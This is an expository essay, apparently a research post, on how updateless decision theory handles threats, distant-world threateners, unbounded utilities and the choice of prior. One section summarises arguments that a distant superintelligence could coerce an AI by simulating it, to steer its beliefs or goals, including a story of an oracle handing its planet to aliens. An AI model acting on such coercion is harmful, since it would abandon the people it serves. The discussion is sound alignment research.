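An agent could also yield to a threat with probability s and otherwise refuse. Whether this helps depends on how much the threatener can foresee. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish learning the probabilities of another player's actions (mixed-strategy simulation) from learning which action the player will take (pure-strategy simulation). A player facing a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gains nothing from knowing those probabilities, but can win every time by knowing the robot's next move.

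Suppose first that a responsive threatener sees only s. The earlier condition on the share of yielders in a population then applies to a single agent, and threatening it is worthwhile only if

s > k / (k + g)

where g is again the threatener's gain when a target yields and k his loss when one refuses. If g is 1 and k is 10, the agent can yield with probability 10/11, or about 91% of the time, and the threatener still has nothing to gain. (At exactly 10/11 he is indifferent. One can assume that he then stays away, or lower s very slightly.)

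Responsive threateners now leave the agent alone, just as if it always refused. Unconditional ones still threaten it, but it yields to most of them. With q at 0.2, r at 0.8, d at 1 and H at 10, the average loss is

0.2 × (10/11 × 1 + 1/11 × 10) ≈ 0.36

Always yielding would lose 1 and always refusing would lose 2, so randomising is much better than either. Lowering s would lead to more punishments without deterring anyone else, while raising it would bring back the responsive threateners, and the agent would then do better to always yield. With these numbers, always yielding is the best policy only if q is above 0.55, compared with 0.1 when the agent couldn't randomise.

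The idea of yielding just rarely enough that a threat doesn't benefit the threatener comes from *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Yudkowsky's rule for the Ultimatum Game fits the same formula. A player who demands $6 instead of an even split gains $1 if the other player accepts and loses $5 if they refuse, so k/(k + g) is 5/6. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that the probability of yielding should fall further below the break-even point for greedier demands, so that someone who asks for 7 does worse on average than someone who asks for 6.

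A shortfall is useful against threats too, because the agent will seldom know g and k exactly. In the example above, yielding with probability 0.8 raises the average loss only from 0.36 to 0.56. Yielding with probability 0.92, which is slightly too often, attracts every responsive threatener and raises the average loss to 1.72. The method also works poorly if punishing does the threatener little harm. If k were only 0.5, the agent could yield no more than a third of the time without inviting threats. It would then lose 1.4 on average, so it should always yield instead.

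Now suppose that the threatener can foresee the outcome of the random choice. He makes his threat on exactly those occasions when the agent is going to yield, and the average loss is

s(q + r)d + (1 − s)qH

This is a weighted average of the losses from always yielding and always refusing, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. With s at 10/11 and q at 0.2, it comes to about 1.09, slightly worse than always yielding. The agent therefore needs randomness that the threatener can't predict. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction with a puzzle about a man trying to avoid Death, who can predict where he will go. A pseudorandom choice doesn't help him because Death can predict that too, but a truly random coin gives him an even chance of escape.

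Prediction may also cost money. In one game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, a lender can pay to inspect a borrower's robot before trusting it with $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000, and if it defects, the lender loses the whole loan. A lender who has inspected the robot will still lend if it cooperates at least about 83% of the time, so the borrower can lower its rate of cooperation to that level. But the lender then cannot recover the cost of the inspection, and in the only equilibrium the lender makes no loan.

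A threatener similarly gains nothing by threatening an agent that yields at the break-even rate, so he has no reason to pay for a prediction. He might leave the agent alone. But if he expects most people to yield, he might threaten the agent without predicting its response, and then he counts as an unconditional threatener. An agent that expects this should estimate the loss from randomising at more than 0.36.

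### Common errors in the calculation

H should include only the harm that refusing causes. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss XOR blackmail, a case where it is easy to include too much. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is a sure sign that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But her policy doesn't affect whether there are termites. If their prior probability is 1%, a policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average, and a policy of paying loses $990 more. Including the $1,000,000 in H would lead her to pay someone who can't harm her.

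A refuser's low chance of being threatened is also not enough on its own to justify refusing. In the blackmail case with the higher error rate, a refuser escapes blackmail 99.89% of the time, yet the agent should still pay. The agent has to multiply the small remaining chance by the harm and compare the result with the loss from yielding.

People can make the opposite mistake by calculating the loss from yielding using only the threats that the agent would receive whatever its policy. In Chicken with p at 0.05, this gives swerving an average loss of 0.05, a tenth of the loss from daring. The correct average loss is 1, because a policy of swerving leads the normal predictors to dare as well.

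The most serious error is to use the posterior in place of q. Alice, with p at 0.05 and a policy of daring, sees the predictor dare and becomes certain that he is crazy. If she puts 1 into the calculation instead of 0.05, her expected loss appears to be 10 from daring and 1 from swerving, so she swerves. But a normal predictor would foresee this and dare too, so her average loss is 1, whereas sticking to the prior would have kept it at 0.5. An agent who uses the posterior yields to every threat for which d is less than H, just as an updateful agent does, so the result shows nothing about UDT.

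This error is easy to miss because q/(q + r) is itself a conditional probability, the probability that a threatener is unconditional given that he has threatened an agent whose policy is to yield. For an agent whose policy is to refuse, the corresponding probability is 1 if responsive threateners predict perfectly, and about 51% in the example with 5% unconditional threateners and 95% accuracy. Anyone who puts either of those figures on the left side of the inequality will conclude that a UDT agent should yield, even in cases where it should refuse.

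## Threateners in worlds the agent never visits

Most of the threateners so far have been people the agent might meet. But when Omega punishes refusal only if a coin lands tails, a UDT agent that has seen heads still pays, because of a world it has already ruled out. A threatener in such a world only needs to predict what the agent does in the actual world and to control something the agent values in the threatener's world.

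### Lizard World

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent whose prior gave it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful theory would recommend. The agent turns out to be on Earth, where there are no lizards, and Omega proposes a counterfactual mugging.

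With the earlier figures, a policy of paying Omega is worth $450 on Earth and nothing in Lizard World, or $225 on average. If the lizards' reward is R, a policy of refusing is worth nothing on Earth and R in Lizard World, or R/2 on average, so the agent should refuse if R is more than $450. An observer would take it for an updateful agent, but it refuses only because it still gives weight to Lizard World, which an updateful agent would have ruled out.

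An updateful agent on Earth would ignore the lizards, so an agent that refuses Omega to please them is already updateless. Demski therefore has the lizards disregard the agent's response to their own incentive, which is itself a counterfactual mugging, and judge only the rest of its policy.

According to Demski, the common claim that UDT pays in counterfactual muggings is true only if nothing else in the prior interferes, which is a large assumption. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what its world is like, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds.

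The same lizards can remove UDT's protection against ordinary blackmail. Suppose the agent on Earth faces the cautious researcher with the virus, whom updateful agents pay $100 million. If the lizards offer more than $100 million for updateful conduct, the UDT agent should adopt a policy of paying too. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million on Earth for a reward it knows it will never receive.

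### A demand from a distant world

Lizard World has an enormous prior weight, but a distant threatener with a large enough stake can manage with very little. Suppose that a distant world has prior weight ε, and that its inhabitants will punish the agent there by S unless it pays c in every other world. A policy of paying loses c with probability 1 − ε, and a policy of refusing loses S with probability ε. UDT therefore pays when

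εS > (1 − ε)c

If ε is one in a million and c is 100, the agent should pay once S exceeds 99,999,900, or about 100 million.

Worlds without a threatener matter here, unlike in the yielding inequality, because the agent pays in those worlds and their weight counts against paying. This gives some protection, because most of the prior favors keeping the money.

The protection is weaker if the demand applies only in a few worlds. If the agent would have to comply only in worlds with a total weight of δ, the condition for yielding becomes εS > δc. Under a broad prior, the agent's own world may have a weight of at most one in a million. A threatener in a distant world of equal weight, who cares only about what the agent does in its own world, can then make the agent give up 100 by threatening a punishment of just over 100.

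Nobody has to deliver the demand, because it affects the calculation through the prior alone. For the same reason, a stranger can't increase ε by describing a distant world and its terrible inhabitants. An updateful agent might take the story as slight evidence that they exist, but a UDT agent gives them whatever weight they had before he spoke. (A story that alerts the agent to a possibility its prior left out altogether is a different matter, and revised theories have to deal with it.)

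### What evidence does

One bit of evidence against a hypothesis halves its odds, so a hundred bits divide them by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A hundred coin flips can provide that much evidence. If a world predicts that the coins will land at random, and a rival hypothesis correctly predicts every result, the flips provide a hundred bits of evidence against that world.

Suppose that the distant inhabitants threaten a loss of one billion. Before the evidence comes in, refusing has an expected cost of 1,000 and paying costs about 100, so both updateful and updateless agents have a reason to pay. Afterwards, an updateful agent gives the distant world a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³⁷. Its expected loss from refusing falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁸, and the threatener would need a stake of roughly 10³⁸ to give it a reason to pay.

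The UDT agent still loses 1,000 by refusing and about 100 by paying. The evidence is an input to its policy, and the distant inhabitants respond to what the policy outputs for that input. They would punish the agent for refusing even if it knew that they don't exist. If they responded only to what the agent does before it sees the coins, it could stop paying afterwards, because its later actions wouldn't affect them. The evidence therefore matters to a UDT agent only when the demand depends on that evidence.

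### What can block the demand

A responsive threatener in a distant world, like a nearby one, has no reason to punish an agent that refuses, so only unconditional threateners should count towards ε. If these make up a thousandth of the weight in the earlier example, the necessary stake rises from 100 million to 100 billion.

This removes many distant threats, but not the lizards' threat, because they want updateful behaviour for its own sake. It also doesn't rule out offers. Someone in another world who would reward the agent only for doing what they want here is in much the same position as Omega. UDT has the same reason to accept that offer as it has to pay Omega, if the reward is large enough given that world's weight.

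Opposite demands might also cancel. For every world that punishes refusal, one can imagine another that punishes payment, just as one can imagine No-mega alongside Omega. Let the two worlds have weights ε₁ and ε₂ and the same stake S. Ignoring the tiny difference they make to the cost of paying, the agent now pays when

(ε₁ − ε₂)S > c

With ε₁ at one in a million, c at 100 and S at one billion, the second world must have at least 90% of the first one's weight to stop the payment. If S is one trillion, it needs at least 99.99%. As the stakes grow, the two weights must be closer, so cancellation is less reliable against larger threats.

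There is no general reason to expect so close a match. Under a prior that halves a world's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, a one-bit difference gives one world twice the weight of its opposite. The threateners' motives aren't symmetrical either, since it is easier to think of a reason to want the agent's resources than a reason to punish it for handing them over. If the world where the agent is punished for paying has more weight, the agent has a distant reason to refuse. That does no harm when refusing is right anyway, but it can stop the agent from making a payment it should make, just as the lizards stop it from paying Omega.

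A bounded utility function limits S directly. Let M be the difference between the best and worst utilities that the agent assigns to anything. No threatener can take away more than M, so a distant world can extract c only if

ε > c / (M + c)

If M is one million and c is 100, the agent yields to a threat from the distant world only if that world has a weight of at least about one in ten thousand. If the weight is one in a million, the agent gives nothing, however terrible the threat. The threshold depends on the size of the payment as a fraction of everything the agent could gain or lose.

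The agent still gives in to small demands. The threatener in the one-in-a-million world can extract a concession worth up to about 1, and threateners in other worlds can make their own demands. If distant threateners have a tenth of the prior between them and each can threaten the full range, their demands could add up to about 11% of M. A bound also doesn't help with Lizard World, which has so much prior weight that a modest reward is enough to sway the agent.

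### When stakes outrun probabilities

Without a bound, the probability ε may not shrink faster than the stakes S grow. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a few dollars and threatens to cause an astronomically large harm if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can name any harm he likes. If the probability that he can inflict a harm of size H falls in proportion to 1/H, the expected harm stays the same as H grows. If it falls more slowly, he can always find an H large enough to make you pay.

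Under priors based on description length, the probability falls much too slowly to offset the growing harm. Writing 10^(10^100) instead of 10^100 takes five more characters, or 40 bits at eight bits per character. This divides the prior weight by about a trillion, while the harm grows by a factor with about 10^100 digits.

Pascal's mugging is a problem for updateful agents too, because the stranger claims to have his powers in the world they share. These agents can at least investigate him. A UDT agent can also investigate, and can refuse a mugger who turns out to be powerless, provided that no mugger in another world reacts to that refusal. A distant threatener does react to it, so nothing the agent learns in its own world can settle whether it should refuse.

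The mathematics of the problem is worse than the story suggests. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives an input k to an unknown environment f and receives a number f(k), to which it assigns a utility. It gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data, and these probabilities never fall below some positive lower limit that a program could compute. The expected utility of k is the sum

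Σ P(f) × U(f(k))

De Blanc lists all programs in order and lets B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n returns on k. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including one over the lower limit on the probabilities. If the utility function is unbounded in a sense that a program can verify, then for each record-setting program there is an environment that fits all the agent's data and, on k, produces a gain or loss at least as large as the record. Infinitely many environments f therefore have utilities of size at least 1/P(f). Each adds or subtracts at least 1, so the sum does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has well-defined expected utilities under such a prior only if it is bounded.

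De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and compares whole policies. If the agent's utility function has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function has no lower bound either, the expected utility is always undefined. Evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the environments that cause it are consistent with everything the agent has seen. The theorem also applies before the agent has seen anything, which is when UDT evaluates policies.

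Under de Blanc's assumptions, UDT recommends nothing to an agent with unbounded utilities, because there are no expected utilities to compare. It therefore doesn't imply that the agent should give in to every distant threatener. Calculating εS for one frightening world and then giving in would be a mistake, because infinitely many other worlds have stakes at least as large for their weight, and in some of them the stakes may favor refusing.

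De Blanc's theorem depends on assumptions that one could reject. The 2009 paper assumes that the agent's utility depends only on its perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing their family but not about the family itself. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, and whether that agent's expected utilities exist depends on what it values. One could also exclude some computable environments from the prior, or use a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest answer.

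*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an older argument for bounded utilities, from the economist Robert Aumann, that doesn't involve computation. If utilities were unbounded, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would make you prefer the gamble to a long and happy life. Aumann thought this absurd and concluded that utilities should be bounded. The paper's own proposal escapes the argument by giving a long and happy life infinite utility, so that no finite prize can outweigh it. This is a poor defence against distant threats, because if a threatener can take away something of infinite utility, any fixed positive ε is enough to outweigh any finite c.

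### Payments that never end

A UDT agent may also have to keep paying for the rest of its existence. In another of Demski's cases, a coin has landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. You pay. A week later Omega asks again because of the same coin toss, and tells you it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what you would do on tails and given you $10,000 for every week in which the simulated you paid.

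Each week's payment is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

by the prior. Demski assumes that every dollar matters equally but that later weeks count for less, since otherwise the totals would be infinite. If each week counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the payments add up to the equivalent of 1,000 weeks' worth, and paying for ever is worth $4.95 million. Stopping at any point only gives up some of this. The agent never learns anything that would change the calculation, because it knew how the coin had landed when it made the first payment.

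By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing. Demski suspects that many readers who were happy to pay at first will now feel foolish for giving up so much for a heads world that never existed. For those who don't, Demski suggests replacing the coin with a binary digit of π. The agent may have thought 0 and 1 equally likely at the start, but there was never a possible world in which the digit was different.

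A punishment would work as well as a reward, as it would with a single payment. If Omega took $10,000 on heads for every week in which the agent would have refused on tails, paying would again be better than refusing by an expected $4,950 a week, and the agent would pay forever.

The payments never end because the stake grows with them. If a distant threatener demanded $100 a week but could inflict only one punishment, the agent would compare that punishment with the whole series of payments. At a weight of one in a million and with the same discounting, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing about $100 billion for the agent to pay, compared with $100 million if the threatener demanded only one payment.

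Repetition doesn't obviously add a new objection to UDT. An agent that paid Omega one large sum instead of weekly instalments would be making the same trade, though it would look generous or foolish only once. The weekly version does make it more vivid that the agent never stops acting on a possibility it has ruled out. A learning rule that eventually made the agent update on the coin would end the payments, but the agent would also lose the later rewards in the heads world.

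### Coercion by simulated copies

A remote power can influence updateful agents too, if it can make them unsure where they are. In Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force's messages are always true.

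Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should now consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. In the example Elga uses to argue for this, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and then duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Al should still think that heads is 10% likely, and learning that he is Al shouldn't change this. Elga argues that it should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. To meet all three conditions, Al must give 45% each to "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate", and 5% to each of the two heads cases, so he should think he is equally likely to be either man.

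To defend the controversial step, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails. He says that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this is circular, because it can be justified only by assuming that being Al and being the duplicate are equally likely. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that indifference principles usually rest on confusing having no idea of the probabilities with knowing that they are equal, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

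If Elga is right, more duplicates make the coercion stronger. With 999 of them, Dr. Evil should be 99.9% confident that he is a duplicate, and even a mild punishment might make him surrender. Further evidence about his surroundings wouldn't help, because the duplicates would see the same things. So the hundred bits that protected an updateful agent from an ordinary distant threat wouldn't work against a threatener who can show them to every copy.

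Elga's principle, however, applies only to people within one possible world, and he rejects as absurd the idea that you should give equal credence to every possible world containing someone in your state. So the principle covers a remote power in another part of the actual universe. If the power exists only in some other possible world, running more copies raises the agent's confidence that it is in that world only if the agent also favours worlds in proportion to how many copies they contain. If ε is one in a million and the power runs a billion copies, an agent that counts this way would put the odds that it is a copy at about 1,000 to 1.

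Yudkowsky describes a version for AI systems in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of an AI, or of other AIs that the first AI can't tell apart from itself. The AI concludes that a simulation is the most likely cause of its experiences, so the superintelligence can determine what the AI believes about its surroundings. Yudkowsky credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with noticing the security problem, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion that a friendly AI might use simulations to manipulate an unfriendly one.

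Yudkowsky expects this to work by default under three conditions. First, the AI must reason about what causes its experiences. Second, it must think that distant superintelligences care about what happens in our part of the universe and choose by a logical decision theory (a family that includes UDT and FDT), so that they take account of how the AI will model them. Third, its preferences must depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that someone could exploit. The damage comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence. The superintelligence would most like to be believed without running any simulations, but it would be worth running a few that take little compute to gain control of everything the AI might later control.

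The simulations needn't be very detailed. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an AI oracle that hands its planet over to aliens because it believes it is in a simulation designed to influence oracles. A poor farmer protests that nobody would simulate his whole life for that. The oracle replies that he exists only in the one sentence he has just spoken, so nobody had to simulate the rest of his life.

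Yudkowsky advises keeping most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano thinks this is futile if humans can already imagine such scenarios, but he is more optimistic about simpler remedies. He argues that an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation will keep making wrong predictions, and after the hundredth it should have learned that it isn't in one. He regards giving equal probability to every observer as a critical failure of learning. The reply on the same page is that the superintelligence may actually run the simulations, in which case the AI's belief isn't an error that experience would correct. Threats are especially hard to test this way, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real, whereas a promised reward that never arrives is evidence against the simulation.

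UDT avoids the question of which copy the agent is. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory*, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT, likewise has agents choose based on how their decisions are linked to their copies' decisions. One policy determines what the original and all the copies do, and the agent adds up the results. A billion copies in a world of weight ε don't change that weight, so they can affect the decision only by increasing S.

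Whether a UDT agent gives in to such threats depends on its utility function. Suppose again that ε is one in a million, that paying takes 100 from the original and nothing from the copies, and that the simulators will take 1 from each of a billion copies if the agent refuses. If the agent values every copy's welfare separately, S is one billion and it loses 1,000 on average by refusing, so it pays. An updateful agent also pays, because the billion copies make the odds 1,000 to 1 that it is a copy itself. But if the UDT agent cares only about the average copy, S is 1 and it refuses. Dr. Evil doesn't care about any duplicates the Force might make, so under UDT he has no reason to surrender.

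A policy of refusing also gives responsive simulators no reason to run the copies. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a commenter suggests that such problems may belong more to decision theory than to the theory of knowledge, since an agent can decline to do what its simulators want. An updateful agent can't use this answer if it already thinks it is almost certainly a copy and doesn't want to be punished. A UDT agent can use it, except against simulators who would run and punish the copies anyway.

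All this assumes that the agent's utility function is already fixed. Yudkowsky's main worry was about an AI that still has to work out what it should value, for instance by identifying the programmers who cause its keystrokes and finding out what they really want. The distant superintelligence could supply programmers of its own inside a simulation. If the AI then generalises from them, refusing threats won't protect it, because the superintelligence will have changed the AI's goals.

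## Choosing the prior over worlds

Two agents can both follow UDT, face the same threat and agree about what each kind of threatener would do, yet choose differently because they have different priors. This is possible because UDT specifies how an agent should use its prior but doesn't specify which prior it should have.

Two test cases show how much depends on this. In the first, the agent meets a threatener who demands 1 and can destroy 10. By the yielding inequality, it should yield if more than a tenth of possible threateners are unconditional. In the second, an unconditional threatener in a distant world wants the agent to give up 100 in its own world, and will otherwise cause a loss of one billion in his. The agent should pay if his world has more than one ten-millionth as much weight as the worlds where it would have to pay. (This assumes that the agent's utilities are bounded, so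 that its expected utilities exist, but that a loss of one billion is still possible.)

### Building a prior from a story

The simplest prior is the one given in the problem. It is ideal for explaining the theory because everyone can check the same calculation. The agent refuses the threatener it meets if 5% of threateners in the problem are unconditional, and yields if 20% are. A distant threatener has no weight unless the problem includes one.

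Few stories supply a whole prior, though. Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that some descriptions can serve as a prior as they stand. Newcomb's problem is an example. You can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Counterfactual mugging is different because the story begins after the coin has landed. A prior that took this literally would give zero probability to the other side of the coin, and UDT would refuse to pay. To get the usual verdict that UDT pays, people start the prior before the toss and give each side a probability of one half.

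Any claim about what UDT recommends in response to a threat depends on assumptions about how far back the prior starts and what the threatener might have done instead. Suppose a man has threatened to burn down your shop unless you pay him. Read literally, this describes a prior under which the threat arrives whatever your policy is, so UDT recommends paying. But he may have first studied all the shopkeepers in town and avoided those who would refuse. If the prior starts before he chose his targets, the same story can favour refusing.

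Demski also says that a real agent in one of these stories would need to have existed for some time, learned about the world, and gained good evidence that it now faces the problem. The usual verdict also requires that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes, as the lizards do in Lizard World.

On this view, the background that people add to such stories matters because an agent could have learned from it what problem it faces. With Omega, that background is a long record of honest and accurate predictions. For a blackmailer, the equivalent would be a record of leaving refusers alone.

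### What a UDT agent can learn about threateners

An agent without a problem statement must get its prior from somewhere else, such as the beliefs it had before it knew much about anything. Even a prior that uninformed can still be useful for deciding how to respond to actual threateners.

Suppose the agent gives equal prior weight to a harsh world, where half of all threateners are unconditional, and a mild one, where 2% are. In both worlds, the other threateners predict its policy perfectly, and the agent is certain to face a threatener of one kind or the other. Averaged over the two worlds, 26% of threateners are unconditional, so an agent that had to respond the same way every time should yield.

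However, the agent reads the local crime records before any threat arrives, and these are reassuring with probability 90% in the mild world and 10% in the harsh one. Its policy can make its response to a threat depend on what the records showed. The response it chooses for reassuring records matters only in worlds where the records are reassuring. In those worlds, 6.8% of threateners are unconditional, so the agent should refuse. In worlds where the records are alarming, 45.2% are unconditional, so it should yield.

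The agent can use the records this way because it reads them whatever its policy is, and because nobody in the other worlds reacts to what it does after reading them. It can't use the threat itself this way, since a policy of yielding makes the threat more likely to arrive.

With enough evidence of the right kind, agents with quite different priors should reach similar conclusions about a threatener they meet. Evidence doesn't lead them to agree about distant threateners, who still affect an agent's choice after it has ruled out their worlds.

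### The agent's earliest beliefs

Cole Wyeth (2025) reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists produced no agreement on how early the prior should be. The strongest view is that it should be as early as possible, even from before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about the agent's code when deciding whether to create it.

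An early prior protects the agent from threateners who commit first, and the earlier the prior, the fewer commitments the agent has to take as given. If a threatener shows the agent an irrevocable commitment on Monday and the agent fixes its prior on Tuesday, it takes the commitment as given and yields. A prior fixed on Sunday still gives weight to worlds where the threatener would have left a refuser alone.

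An agent that reasons as if it had not yet been created knows nothing about the universe except what it can work out by pure reason. Wyeth thinks this ignorance massively amplifies any flaw in the prior. In the second test case, the agent will probably pay, because it has no evidence yet against the distant world. Its own world is only one of a vast number and may have a tiny weight, and the distant world needs just one ten-millionth of that weight for the agent to pay.

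It is also unclear what the earliest beliefs should be. Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, argues that they have to represent total ignorance, but that any particular set of weights contains some information. One could reply that evolution built useful information into our genes before we observed anything. Dai answers that we can trust this information only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and that we would then have to ask what evolution's own starting prior should be.

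### The Solomonoff prior

The best-known prior for an agent that has observed nothing is the Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds with short descriptions. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it a tape of random bits. The tape begins with a particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A world's weight is the total probability of all the programs that generate it:

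P(w) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that output w

If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. A world's shortest program usually contributes the most to its weight, so the weight is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of that program in bits. A world whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

This prior is attractive mainly because it explains why we can learn from experience. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi compares the hypothesis that the sun rises every day with the hypothesis that it rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Both fit every observation made before that date. The second needs a longer program to encode the exception, so it starts with less weight. Since every computable world has some weight, an agent can in principle learn that it is in any of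 them. When it meets a threatener, it can use what it has learned about people like him.

In the second test case, the verdict depends on how much longer the shortest program for the distant world is than the shortest program for the agent's world. Suppose the agent would have to pay only in its own world. Then the distant threatener can extract 100 if the difference is at most 23 bits, because the stake is ten million times the demand and 2²³ is about 8.4 million. If he can take away one trillion, the difference can be up to 33 bits. His world's program may not be longer at all, since a short program that contains only simple laws might generate a universe in which such threateners evolve. If those laws are simpler than ours, that universe has more weight than our own.

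The definition also leaves open which universal machine to use. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes a world's weight by at most a fixed factor. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior point out that this factor stops mattering with unlimited evidence. Matolcsi replies that nobody has unlimited evidence, and that on a sufficiently contrived machine, a very short program can encode the laws of physics together with Bigfoot standing in the next room. He wants a better answer to someone who believes Bigfoot is there than that such a machine exists.

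A UDT agent never reduces the weight of a distant threatener's world, however much evidence it gets. If the translation program takes 50 bits, two UDT agents with different machines could disagree about that weight by a factor of about a quadrillion, and nothing they could observe would bring them closer. One might pay a threatener whom the other ignores.

Dai had given up on the Solomonoff prior as an objective standard by 2007, in mailing-list posts that he later republished in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019). He saw no reason to privilege one universal Turing machine over another, and he objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics. An AI with this prior could be stuck believing that nothing uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. He tried weighting worlds by the length of their descriptions in set theory instead, but he had to choose a set theory, and some structures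 might not be describable in it. An agent with the Solomonoff prior would ignore a threatener in an uncomputable world, but only because it had assumed without evidence that he couldn't exist.

### The agent's present beliefs

Wyeth's later post, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), recommends a much more recent starting point. An AI agent that followed UDT from something like the Solomonoff prior would sacrifice value in its own universe for the sake of universes that its designers know aren't theirs. Wyeth calls this sacrifice a tax. He would rather the agent kept updating at least until it knows more than its designers do. A person who wants to follow UDT should likewise start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at the moment.

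Wyeth grants that sufficiently powerful agents would choose to stop updating if they could, but he sees no strong reason for them to undo updates they have already made. In his example, Omega tosses a coin and offers you $10 on tails. On heads it pays $1,000, but only if you would have turned down the $10. If you hear about the offer before you know how the coin landed, turning down the $10 is worth $500 on average and taking it is worth $5. If you first learn that the coin landed tails and only then hear about the offer, he thinks taking the $10 seems to be your best option.

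In the first test case, an agent that fixed its prior yesterday, when it thought that 5% of threateners were unconditional, refuses today's threat. If it fixes its prior only after the threat arrives, it yields, as an updateful agent would. A threatener therefore has a reason to make the threat before the agent fixes its prior. Wyeth thinks this matters little for humans, because he believes real life contains essentially no problems in which others predict our choices in this way. Blackmail is arguably an exception, since a blackmailer can choose victims by how he expects them to respond.

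An agent that uses its recent beliefs as its prior does much better against the distant threatener. If it has already seen a hundred bits of evidence against the threatener's world, that world has almost no weight in its prior, so it refuses. This protects it only against threateners in worlds it has already ruled out. If it rules out another world tomorrow, it may go on paying threateners in that world as long as it keeps today's prior.

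### Priors over types of threatener

An agent might also assign weights directly to the types of threatener it could face. Macé and colleagues mention two ways to do this for Alice in the game of Chicken, where the unconditional type is the crazy predictor who always dares.

One way to choose the prior is to treat the two types of predictor as equally likely, an example the paper calls unrealistic. This requires no knowledge and favours neither type. Alice would think there was a 50% chance that the predictor was crazy, and she would swerve, because always daring would lose her 5 on average and swerving would lose her 1. In general, an agent with this prior yields whenever the demand is less than half the harm.

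But this depends on how the agent counts types. If it distinguishes nineteen kinds of responsive threatener by their motives and only one unconditional kind, the unconditional share falls to 5% and the agent refuses. Counting also matters with the distant threatener. If the agent considers only a world where he punishes refusal and a world without him, his world has half the weight and the agent pays. If it also considers a world where he punishes payment, the two threats cancel and the agent keeps its 100.

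The more realistic suggestion is to ask how threateners come to be the way they are. Macé and colleagues imagine Alice considering which evolutionary processes shape her possible opponents and what mix of strategies they produce. In the earlier example, a threatener demands $1,000 and threatens to destroy $10,000. If only a tenth of people yield, threatening everybody loses money, so anyone who tries it will probably give up or go broke. Unconditional threateners might then be rare, perhaps 3% of the total, and the agent should refuse. If 60% yield, threatening everybody gains $400 per target on average, so unconditional threats may become common, and an agent that meets a threatener may have to yield.

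This method at least uses relevant facts, but it can't supply the whole prior. Alice needs some credence in each process before she can work out what they imply. Her knowledge of evolution and the economics of extortion also comes from her own world, so it doesn't determine how much weight she should give to worlds with other laws.

The table gives the verdicts on the two test cases.

| Prior | Threatener the agent meets | Distant threatener |
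|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the problem | Refuse at 5% unconditional, yield at 20% | Refuse unless the problem includes him |
| Earliest beliefs | Depends on what the agent has since learned about threateners | Probably pay |
| Solomonoff prior | Depends on what the agent has since learned about threateners | Pay if his world's program is at most 23 bits longer |
| Present beliefs | Refuse if the estimate was 5% before the threat; yield if the agent fixes its prior afterwards | Refuse if evidence has already ruled out his world |
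| Indifference between types | Yield with two types, refuse with twenty | Depends on which types the agent lists |
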